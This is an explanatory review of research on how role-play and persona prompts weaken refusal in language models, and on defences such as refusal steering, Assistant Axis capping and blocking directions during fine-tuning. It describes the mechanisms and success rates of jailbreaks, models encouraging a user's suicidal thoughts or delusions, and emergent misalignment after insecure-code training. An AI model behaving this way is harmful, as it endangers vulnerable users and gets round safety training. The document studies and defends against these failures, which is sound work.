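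A more basic problem with using the repair as a defence is that the researchers added r − d only to harmful prompts, and an operator doesn't know in advance which prompts are harmful. Adding the same vector to every prompt can make the model refuse more, but it can't restore the lost contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, because it leaves the difference between them at that layer unchanged.

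A second set of experiments measured how this affects refusal. The researchers divided each role-play text into the role, the scenario around the request and the closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations of these segments being present or absent. For each segment, they made a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation with the segment from the mean activation without it. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, when they steered against the scenario with the closing instructions present. Each figure is an average over two role-play texts and two layers, edited one at a time.

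| Model | Harmful, no role | Harmless, no role | Harmful, role present | Harmless, role present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 | +18.8 | +2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 | +79.9 | +70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 | +14.0 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The edit made Gemma refuse nearly everything. In the other three models, it did much less once the role was present, even though the researchers recomputed the vector with the role in place. Rotation alone therefore can't explain the weaker effect. The role may suppress refusal through another mechanism, so that undoing the scenario's effect is no longer enough to make the model refuse.

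The role was not the main reason these attacks worked. Adding only a role to a plain request raised harmful compliance, the share of answers that give real help with the harmful goal, by an average of 3.7 percentage points in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Adding the role to the other two segments raised it by 12.4 points across all four models. The second result is not robust, because the judge marked about 16% of all answers in this experiment as uncertain, and relabelling those answers in the worst way could turn the increase into a decrease. Still, a defence that only keeps the model from changing character may leave much of a role-play attack's effect in place.

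A more selective edit worked in Llama. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers ran each request with and without the scenario, then copied the outputs of three heads in one layer from the run without the scenario into the run with it. On 258 requests, the edit lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points and raised refusal by 62.8. Refusal of the harmless counterparts rose by only 0.4 points, probably because each request received its own replacement outputs instead of a shared vector.

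That selectivity depends on a second run without the scenario. An operator who could separate the scenario from the request could give the model the plain request instead. The test also can't show that the edit preserves useful answers, because only 14.3% of the answers to harmless requests were useful before the edit.

Chowdhury and colleagues could not establish what the three heads respond to, because the effect changed when they reworded the instructions. They also leave open whether the heads act through the contrast measured at the start of the reply. Their experiments show that activations there influence refusal, but nobody has yet traced the steps from the request to the refusal.

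### Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona

A model can also begin a reply with a refusal and then comply. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports this in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. The paper's defence first uses a probe to check whether the prompt is harmful. If it is, the defence adds a refusal direction to the outputs of selected layers, before those outputs join the residual stream, and keeps adding it until the reply ends.

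Steering reduced the attack success rate to 5.0% and 16.5% on two other kinds of attack, but role-play attacks still succeeded 30.0% of the time, down from 81.5%. With steering, 169 of the 200 replies to the role-play attack opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 without it. In 28 of those 169, the model then explicitly returned to the harmful request. A check of only the opening words would count these replies as refusals. Stronger steering stopped the model from returning to the request but made the text degenerate.

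Bosco and Srinivasan therefore looked for a second direction, the average change that the role-play text makes to the activations of a harmful request. They call this the persona component, although it represents everything the text adds, not just the character. They tested the two interventions separately and together in a simpler setup that suppressed this component at one layer.

| Intervention in Falcon-Mamba-7B | Attack success rate |
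| --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona component | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

Suppressing the persona component had almost no effect by itself but made strengthening the refusal direction more effective. Strengthening refusal lowered the log-odds of attack success, estimated from the overall rates, by about 2.0 with the persona component intact and about 2.9 with it suppressed. A gate would produce this kind of interaction. The evidence is modest because it comes from one model and one attack, and no control condition suppressed a random direction instead of the persona component.

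### Why the remedy may not carry over

The persona component pointed away from refusal in all three non-transformer models for which Bosco and Srinivasan report a cosine. The cosine was −0.30 in both Falcon-Mamba and its successor Falcon3-Mamba, and −0.49 in RWKV-6, another recurrent model. In the residual stream of two transformers, the persona component pointed the same way as refusal, with cosines of 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 in Mistral-7B.

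The sign matters because the persona component contributes to the activation along the refusal direction. Suppressing a component that opposes refusal moves the activation towards refusal, but suppressing one that is aligned with refusal removes some of the signal that the defence is meant to strengthen.

The size of the cosine also matters, whatever its sign. Suppose the defence adds a push along the refusal direction and then deletes the component along the persona direction. The deletion removes a fraction cos²θ of the push, where θ is the angle between the two directions. That is 9% at a cosine of −0.30 and 55% at 0.74.

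A role-play text could move a transformer towards refusal and still make it comply, possibly because a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests contains harmfulness as well as refusal. An attack could then increase the harmfulness part and weaken the refusal part while the cosine stays positive.

The two directions are nearly perpendicular in the attention output, before it enters the residual stream. For the same role-play attack, their cosine there is −0.11 in Mistral and 0.08 in Llama. Bosco and Srinivasan intervened at this location in Mistral to defend against a second role-play attack, which succeeded 97.0% of the time without a defence. Strengthening refusal alone reduced the success rate to 77.0%, and suppressing the persona component alone reduced it to 96.0%. Doing both reduced it to 5.0% in a single run.

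Attack success was 100% with the same combination in the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan attribute this to the alignment between the two directions, but it could also be an artefact, because their judge tends to count broken text as a successful attack. Another defence that took its direction from the residual stream also had 100% attack success in Falcon-Mamba, but only 9.5% of the model's replies to harmful prompts were coherent.

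The combined defence doesn't always work, even at the better location. On the original role-play attack, it only reduced the attack success rate on Mistral from 86.0% to 51.0%. It also failed in RWKV-6, where the persona component opposed refusal more strongly than in Falcon-Mamba, and in Zamba2-7B, which combines state-space layers with attention. The sign of the cosine is therefore a reason to expect trouble in transformers, but it doesn't reliably predict where the defence works. An operator would have to test the defence on each model and would need examples of the attack to compute the persona component.

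The experiment is more useful as a test of mechanism than as a defence. The steering starts only after the probe flags a prompt, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that their method without persona suppression did no better than returning a fixed refusal at that point. Both options fail if the probe misses the harm. In RWKV-6, the probe flagged all the harmful prompts when they were plain, but none of them when they were placed inside one well-known role-play attack. Harm may still have been readable along some direction that the probe did not use.

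## Holding a model near its default persona

The defence tested in Falcon-Mamba needed examples of an attack before it could suppress that attack's effect on the activations. A more general approach is to locate the default persona among the characters a model can play, and to intervene whenever the model moves too far from it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The intervention uses a fixed direction, yet it more than halved the rate of harmful answers to attacks that change the persona.

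### From 275 roles to one axis

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, from an editor and a gamer to an oracle and a hive. Each role has five system prompts. The researchers combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it while still identifying as an AI, or did not adopt it.

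A role vector is the average middle-layer activation over all tokens in the answers that adopted the role. Unlike a persona vector, it represents a whole character. Answers that fully adopted a role and answers that partially adopted it gave separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

Lu and colleagues then ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Four directions account for 70% of the variance between role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The largest component runs from ghosts, bards and tricksters to reviewers, analysts and consultants. The order of the roles along it is nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

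On the largest component, the default assistant is close to the consultants' end. If the most extreme roles on each component are placed at 0 and 1, the assistant is only 0.03 from that end. On the next nine components, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The largest component therefore seems to measure how much a character resembles the assistant.

The Assistant Axis captures the same idea more directly:

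v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the fully adopted role vectors)

At the middle layer, the difference in means has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the largest component in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference in means when repeating the work, because the largest component of another model might represent something else.

Moving the activations along the axis also changes behaviour. With a system prompt to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gives its name as Qwen. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

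Part of the axis appears to exist before post-training. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which post-training refines a character the network learned in pre-training.

The axis is only one way to summarise a persona. The components of persona space together explain 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations during ordinary chat replies, and Lu and colleagues say representing the assistant as a single linear direction is likely flawed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) computes a similar contrast between assistant and role-play activations, but uses it only as a measurement scale, without claiming it is the one true assistant direction.

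### Drift without an attack

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for movement away from the assistant end during a conversation. To look for it, they had three frontier models play users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, each up to 15 turns long. The target models had no system prompt or instruction to play a character.

The models stayed within the assistant's usual range in the coding and writing conversations, but ended up much further from the assistant end in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This pattern held for all nine combinations of target model and simulated user.

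Some of these shifts came with dangerous behaviour. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama encouraged an emotionally distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Most of the evidence suggests that drift comes from the latest user message rather than building up gradually, despite its name. A separate text-embedding model turned each user message into a vector, which was used to predict the position of the next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. The second figure is probably low because the movement also depends on the previous message, and consecutive messages tend to be similar.

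One of the attack conversations shows that a model can also move back toward its default persona. The user first told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen's position dropped. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns.

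Comparing topics is complicated because the position is an average over the tokens of the reply, and a reply about grief uses different words from a reply about a software bug. Some of the gap between topics may therefore reflect subject and style, as with the replies in the empathy study. Inserting the same reply into a coding conversation and a therapy-like one would help separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the reply's words.

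*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a small experiment on one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, in which Qwen 3 32B takes on a persona called Aura. Holding the model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies barely changed its position while it processed the user's messages. In this conversation, at least, the position during the user's turn was a poor indicator of which persona would reply. A monitor should therefore measure the model's position on its own tokens.

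### Persona attacks and what position predicts

Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 attacks, covering 44 kinds of harm, from a data set that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. Each attack combines a system prompt describing a character who would probably comply and a harmful question suited to that character. The attacks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers.

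Differences between the studies may explain why these rates seem to conflict with Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that a role by itself did little to raise harmful compliance. Shah and colleagues' characters are much more specific and are tailored to the harm, and many of the questions address the character directly, for example by asking a stalker how he maintains his collection. The studies also use different judges and definitions of harm.

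Steering towards the assistant end of the axis made the models much less likely to give harmful answers. It increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model gave a harmless answer. When an attack told Llama to play an eco-extremist, the unsteered model recommended destroying equipment, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering along this axis therefore has a different effect from steering along the refusal direction, and counting refusals would miss most of its benefit.

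To see how well position predicts harm, the researchers paired each of the 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions and recorded the model's position during its first reply. They then continued each of the 2,750 conversations separately with each of 440 harmful questions. The rate of harmful answers rose with distance from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. Squaring these values shows that a linear relationship with position explains 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

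The angel and demon roles show why the correlation isn't higher. Both are about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures that distance but gives little information about which persona the model has adopted.

Replies near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful answers, while replies far from it sometimes did. In this experiment, an alarm based on position along the axis would therefore miss few dangerous conversations but would also go off for many harmless characters.

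### The capping rule

Adding v all the time would also change replies that are already near the assistant end. Lu and colleagues instead change an activation only when it is too far away:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest component along v that the rule allows. If τ = 4 and the component is 1, then min(1 − 4, 0) = −3, and subtracting −3v raises the component to 4. If the component is instead 6, then min(6 − 4, 0) = 0, so the activation doesn't change. The part of the activation perpendicular to v stays the same in both cases.

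Although the method is called capping, this rule sets a minimum. Replacing min with max would turn it into an upper limit.

The researchers computed a separate axis for each layer and found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. This may be because later layers push the activation away from the assistant end again after an edit. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

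To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured the positions of 912,000 earlier responses per model, from both the default assistant and other characters. They compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as thresholds, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the default assistant's average position is also near the 25th percentile. Since the assistant sits at the high end of the axis, this makes most sense if the percentiles count down from that end. Counting up from the other end might give a much weaker cap, so it is worth checking which end was used before reusing the setting.

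### What capping achieved and what remained

The best settings reduced harmful answers to the persona attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. The paper reports no capping results for Gemma. The researchers also ran four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and found no overall loss of ability. Some settings slightly improved individual scores.

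Applied to attack success rates of 65.3% to 88.5%, a reduction of nearly 60% would still leave the attacks succeeding at least 26% to 35% of the time. Without a persona, the same questions produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Capping therefore removes much of the effect of these attacks, but a capped model under attack is still far less safe than a model without a persona.

The reported result is also probably a little optimistic. Lu and colleagues varied the threshold, the number of layers and their position, then chose the setting that best balanced harm reduction and benchmark scores. They describe only one sample of 1,100 attack prompts for both this comparison and the reported result, and mention no separate test set.

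With 1,100 prompts, the standard error of a 30% rate is about 1.4 percentage points. Choosing the best-scoring of several dozen settings would therefore usually exaggerate the result by only a few points, or somewhat more if prompts about the same kind of harm tend to succeed together. The axis did not come from the attack prompts, which also limits this bias. How well the setting would work on a different family of attacks is less certain.

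The researchers checked the chosen setting on a few long conversations by replaying the user's messages with capping on. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's belief that it was conscious, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress. These examples are encouraging but few, and a real user might have responded differently to the new replies.

The benchmarks are also a weak test of the abilities that capping is most likely to damage. None of the four measures whether the model can play a character or write fiction in an unusual voice, and Lu and colleagues found that requests for such writing move the model away from the assistant end. In the insider-trading example, the capped Qwen still played an information broker but steered the user towards legal options. That is the desired result in this case, but a novelist who wants a convincing villain might not want the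 same change. The paper's measure of overall ability also adds up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

### Why this fixed direction works

Lu and colleagues compute v once for each layer and use it in every conversation. Their result therefore counts against the claim that interventions along a fixed direction always fail when the persona changes.

The Assistant Axis may be more robust than a truth or refusal direction for two reasons. First, its data include hundreds of characters, whereas most concept directions come from one persona. Gilg and colleagues' preference probes worked better on an unseen persona when they were trained on four personas instead of one. Second, the axis only has to measure distance from the default persona, which is easier than representing the same concept inside every character.

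The rule also adjusts the strength of the edit. To first order, capping a single layer changes the behaviour B by

max(τ − ⟨h,v⟩, 0) · ⟨v, g(c)⟩

The first factor is the size of the push, which grows as the model moves away from the assistant end. The second is the effect of a push along v in context c, which capping does not control. If a persona reversed the sign of this effect, the rule would push hardest in the wrong direction when the model was furthest from its default. Harmful answers fell on average, so this was not the usual outcome, but the average does not show how many individual prompts got worse.

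Capping also does not correct changes perpendicular to v. If the angel and the demon both have a component of 1 along v and τ is 4, the rule adds 3v to both, so every difference between them remains at that layer. Zhong and Li's compliant persona would be even harder to correct, because adding their vector moves the model slightly towards the assistant end and so would not bring the component below τ.

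### When fine-tuning changes the persona

Capping also assumes that the assistant end is safe. Fine-tuning can undermine that assumption by changing how the default assistant behaves, even when nobody asks it to play a character. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect mostly disappeared. The model apparently learned from what the code implied about its author as well as from the code itself.

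In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether blocking certain directions during fine-tuning could prevent this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find these directions, Nadaf had the unmodified model write a reply under a neutral system prompt. The model then read the reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

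Nadaf repeated this for many replies in four domains, including code and sports, and found the few main directions of the differences in each domain, which together form a subspace. The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, compared with about 0.0008 expected for random subspaces of the same size.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data from a narrow domain and projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training. A judge counted an answer as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

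| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed during fine-tuning | 27.5% |

The random control rules out the possibility that any projection of this size would work, but it is weaker than it looks. A few random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space carry hardly any of the activation, so removing them changes little. The persona subspace probably carries much more. Nadaf acknowledges that the control doesn't match the share of activation removed. A fairer comparison would remove directions that carry as much of the activation but are unrelated to persona.

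The persona subspace also overlaps with the Assistant Axis, with an average cosine of 0.565 over the three layers where Nadaf intervened, so the projection might have worked by disrupting the assistant persona in general. To check this, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the axis and repeated the experiment. Misalignment was still 0.0%, so the shared part isn't needed for the effect.

Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4% while the text stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. Together with the removal result, this is good evidence that the subspace influences broad misalignment in this model.

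### The narrow behaviour disappeared too

The projection also removed the behaviour that the training data were meant to teach. Nadaf's score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The behaviour was harmful in this experiment, so few people would want to keep it. But the loss would matter to someone who wanted the model to imitate an incompetent adviser for a training exercise and behave well elsewhere.

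The fall to zero is limited evidence about the mechanism, because Nadaf measured the narrow behaviour with the same alignment judge as the broad misalignment. Any intervention that made all the answers aligned would drive both scores to zero. The projection might have removed a tendency towards misalignment or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The role-play test could distinguish these possibilities, but Nadaf did not run it on this model.

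Timing made a large difference. Projecting the subspace out only after fine-tuning, while the model generated its answers, removed about 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Some of the misaligned behaviour probably no longer depended on the subspace by then, or the later intervention was weaker. All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model.

### Penalties that the optimiser can avoid

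A milder option than deleting a trait's component is to penalise movement along the trait's direction during fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues found that this fails because the model learns to express the trait through other directions. Nadaf's summary gives no figures, so the result suggests that penalties can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Suppose, for example, that an activation has two entries and the trait score is their sum. Fitting the training data requires raising the score by 1, and the smallest change that does this is (0.5, 0.5). With a heavy penalty on changing the first entry, the best solution becomes (0, 1). A monitor on the first entry would suggest that the penalty had worked, although the trait score still rises by 1.

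Projecting out the first entry would leave the same loophole. Nadaf's projection may have worked because it removed several directions, which was enough to block the easy alternatives. With this projection, misalignment did not return during a second pass through the training data. Nadaf cites work by Ustaomeroglu and Qu in which misalignment did return despite a penalty on features linked to it.

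It also matters whether training steers the model toward or away from a harmful persona. Chen and colleagues protected models by adding a harmful trait's vector during fine-tuning. Steering away from the persona during training should do the opposite, since the optimiser then compensates by moving the model toward it. Nadaf cites a test by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They trained only one model per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but an increase fits the explanation.

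### Limiting spread by choosing where to train

Another approach restricts which layers are trained instead of changing the activations. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. They measured how often unsafe behaviour appeared in the training domain, such as medical advice, and in other domains, such as home repairs.

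The two rates fall close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 2.3% becomes −2 and 97.7% becomes 2. If Φ⁻¹ is the transformation, then

Φ⁻¹(rate in another domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

A smaller slope β means unsafe behaviour elsewhere rises more slowly as the model learns the trained behaviour. Changes to the learning rate, the length of training and the usual forms of regularisation mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread of unsafe behaviour by making them learn less of the trained behaviour.

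The slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. Suppose that in both cases a model has an unsafe rate of 50% in medicine and 2.3% in home repairs. If the medical rate then rises to 97.7%, the home-repair rate rises to about 23% with the steeper slope but only 10% with the shallower one. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real lines start from different places.

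Training the last layers gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons of unsafe behaviour. Unlike Nadaf's projection, this method can preserve the narrow behaviour while reducing, but not eliminating, its spread. How well it works also depends on the trait, as sycophancy spread to other domains almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

### Persona-model collapse

Fine-tuning could damage the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters, as well as shift the assistant towards a bad character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this damage persona-model collapse. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B in their original form, after fine-tuning on insecure code, and after fine-tuning on secure code as a control. The field rarely studies models without open weights, such as the two GPT models, and only these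 models' answers were available for study.

Each model answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 characters, ten times per question. The answers became more extreme after insecure-code training. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the six-point scale 19% of the time originally, 48% after secure-code training and 73% after insecure-code training.

The models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly as the same character. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as the inverse of the average standard deviation between repeated answers. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so much of the drop came from fine-tuning in general. A broad loss of ability is a less likely explanation, because the models trained on insecure code showed no statistically detectable loss on a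 test of general knowledge.

For Qwen3-235B, they also compared the activations for 1,000 character prompts. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variation:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four components with a variance of 4 each give a ratio of 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 16 but the ratio is about 1.5. Moving every character by the same vector doesn't change the ratio, so a uniform shift towards a darker persona cannot explain a fall in the ratio.

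At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure-code training. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two changes differed by only half a percentage point.

This is modest evidence for collapse, because it comes from one training run per condition and both fine-tuned versions, including the control, were badly impaired. On open-ended questions, Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after training on secure code, the control, and to 51.2 after training on insecure code. The questionnaire results are more convincing, because the pattern appeared in all four model families and GPT-4o remained highly coherent.

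Collapse of the persona space would be a harder problem for capping than a shift of the whole space. If fine-tuning moved every character the same way along the Assistant Axis, pushing the activations back might help. But that push can't restore differences between characters that the model no longer represents. After fine-tuning a model, an operator should recompute the role vectors and the axis, then check that the assistant end is still associated with harmless answers before reusing the old cap.

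## Steering directions that depend on the context

Capping adjusts the size of a push to suit the conversation, but the push always points the same way. Some newer methods let the direction change too. They replace the fixed vector v with a displacement d(x,c), which depends on the input x as well as the concept c:

h → h + α·d(x,c)

A toy example shows what a fixed vector can miss. Suppose a prompt to play a cynic moves the activation by (1, 2) when the task is a film review and by (1, −2) when it is a maths problem. Averaging the two gives a stored vector of (1, 0). It is exactly right on average, but it misses 80% of the squared length of each displacement. The missing part comes from the way persona and task combine:

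interaction = h(persona, task) − h(persona) − h(task) + h(neither)

A vector that stays the same across tasks cannot supply this term. The stored vector is still sufficient if the later layers respond only to the first entry.

A stored vector may also fail to reproduce the effect of a persona prompt because the prompt can act at every layer. Even a perfect copy of its effect at one layer would leave out what later layers take directly from the prompt's tokens.

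### When one vector is enough

Adding multiples of a single vector is called rank-1 steering, because every edit lies on one line. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* examines when this is enough and what makes it take more effort. Its training-free method, GRACE, uses the geometry of the activations to diagnose why a concept is hard to steer, guide how the vector is built and shorten the search for good settings. Methods that learn a context-dependent function can give strong control, but they take more training, have more settings to tune and are harder to interpret, so it makes sense to check first whether a concept needs one.

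In terms of the toy example, a rough check is

share captured by one vector = ‖average of d‖² / average of ‖d‖²

The share is 100% if the displacement never changes and 20% for the cynic. A high share applies only to the contexts sampled, so measuring it on ordinary assistant tasks reveals nothing about a villain prompt. Evidence that trait vectors differ between personas is a reason to include several in the check.

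### What MetaSteer trains

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains one set of changes per model and reuses it for every concept. The changes apply to the four attention matrices in every layer. Two of these matrices determine which earlier tokens matter, a third determines what information those tokens pass on, and the fourth writes the result to the residual stream. MetaSteer adds a trainable matrix of rank 16 to each, for a total of 128 additions in Llama-3.1-8B, and keeps the original parameters frozen.

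The training data come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards thousands of concepts. Each example has an instruction, a description of a concept, a preferred answer that expresses the concept and a rejected answer that doesn't. The researchers used about 165,000 examples for the Llama and Qwen models and 62,000 for the Gemma models. The loss for one example is

−log σ(β[ρ(preferred) − ρ(rejected)])

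Here ρ is the log-probability of an answer under the modified model minus its log-probability under the original, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1. Before training, ρ is 0 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's ρ to 3 and lowers the rejected answer's to −2, the loss falls to 0.47.

The added matrices are the same for every input after training, but their effect isn't. In a simplified form with one attention head, the change in how much token i attends to an earlier token j is

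δ = z_i M z_jᵀ / √d

where z_i and z_j are the two tokens' activations, d is their length, and M is a fixed matrix that combines the old and new parameters. If z_i M is (2, −1), an earlier token with activation (1, 0) gets more attention and one with activation (0, 1) gets less. The same current token therefore receives a different displacement after a different conversation.

In both training and testing, MetaSteer puts a description of the concept the model should express in the user's message, under its own heading. This makes MetaSteer closer to fine-tuning a model to follow a style instruction than to adding a vector. It also means that a persona prompt and the steering instruction are both text in the same context, where one might override the other.

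### How its average displacement compares with a fixed vector

Jafari and colleagues compared MetaSteer's average displacement with the ordinary difference-in-means vector for 150 concepts, using the last layer of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine between the two was relatively high for concepts that change the whole answer, such as its language or format, so a single vector is probably a good approximation for these. It was lower for concepts that affect how an argument develops, including two personas (a sceptical reviewer and a debate opponent).

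The cosine can't measure how much the displacement depends on the input, because it uses an average over inputs. In the toy example, the average displacement of (1, 0) could match the difference-in-means vector exactly, although each displacement is 63 degrees away from it. A low cosine doesn't show context-dependence either, since MetaSteer could be applying some other fixed vector.

It is also unclear how much of the displacement comes from the trained matrices. The researchers define the displacement as the activation with the concept applied minus the activation without it. But applying the concept also adds its description to the prompt, and those extra words would move the activation even in the original model. Measuring that movement separately would show how much training contributed.

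The paper also argues that steering changes a response's position in activation space while partly preserving how the response moves from one sentence to the next. Among answers to the same instruction, these movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.06 after shuffling the sentences. But the answers came from the AxBench data sets, not from MetaSteer, and this similarity may just mean that answers to one question tend to make similar points in a similar order.

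### Results on new concepts and inputs

In the internal test data, the concepts are new but every instruction also appears in training, so the external benchmarks are a better test of new inputs. AxBench combines scores for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently into one score out of 2. CLaS-Bench scores steering towards a language out of 100, and PersonalityBench scores expression of the Big Five traits out of 5. Each cell gives the best reference method's score, then MetaSteer's.

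| Model | AxBench | CLaS-Bench | PersonalityBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97, 1.62 | 67.8, 75.4 | 4.94, 4.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32, 1.55 | 84.5, 87.2 | 4.95, 4.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05, 1.51 | 81.1, 85.8 | 4.92, 4.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24, 1.52 | 94.0, 94.7 | 4.93, 4.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35, 1.57 | 62.6, 72.5 | 4.95, 4.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53, 1.59 | 80.4, 81.6 | 4.94, 4.95 |

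The AxBench gains are measured against prompting, so they aren't direct evidence that a context-dependent displacement beats a fixed vector. Prompting is still a reasonable comparison, because MetaSteer also puts the concept in the prompt and prompting was the best method previously reported on that benchmark. The gains came with lower instruction-following scores in five of the six models. PersonalityBench is the closest to a persona test, but all the scores are too near the maximum to show which method is better.

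Jafari and colleagues also steered the models towards emotions while they played games about dividing money, then checked whether the emotions changed their behaviour in the same direction as in people. MetaSteer scored 15 to 22 out of 30 and beat the reference in five of the six models. But random changes would score 15 on average, with a standard deviation of up to about 4, so even the best result is less than two standard deviations above chance.

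The safety test shows a different risk, which is misuse of the steering instruction itself. The researchers split each of 100 harmful requests into a harmless instruction, such as "tell me something useful", and a harmful concept to steer towards. They report that MetaSteer can weaken refusal in some contexts. The test used no role-play or other attack wording, and it did not check whether a model steered towards a safe behaviour, such as honesty, keeps that behaviour when a separate prompt tells it to play a villain.

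Higher benchmark averages can't replace that test. Suppose a method raises a control score from 1.3 to 1.6 in 95% of conversations and lowers it to 0.3 in the 5% where the model plays a villain. The average rises to about 1.54, even though control has mostly failed in the villain conversations, which matter most for safety.

### An axis and a plane for each sample

MetaSteer learns context-dependence but does not explain why it is needed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an explanation in which concepts have fixed directions, but a steering vector's effect varies between samples because those directions overlap. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, moving along one concept's direction must also change others.

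For one sample, let r be the representation of the original output and r_c the representation of a fluent output expressing the target concept c. The difference r_c − r is the sample's axis. This difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts, each with a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts sum to zero because the total lies along the axis.

Suppose the axis is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept. The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are both 27 degrees from the axis, so they have the same cosine with it, but the first is closer to the target concept and the second to the other one. According to the hypothesis, the first should bring out the target more easily.

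In a real model, the perpendicular parts can point in thousands of directions. Gao and colleagues reduce them to a plane, spanned by the target concept's perpendicular part and the main direction of variation among the others. They call the favourable regions of this plane sensitive sectors. The axis and the plane perpendicular to it give the hypothesis its cylindrical shape.

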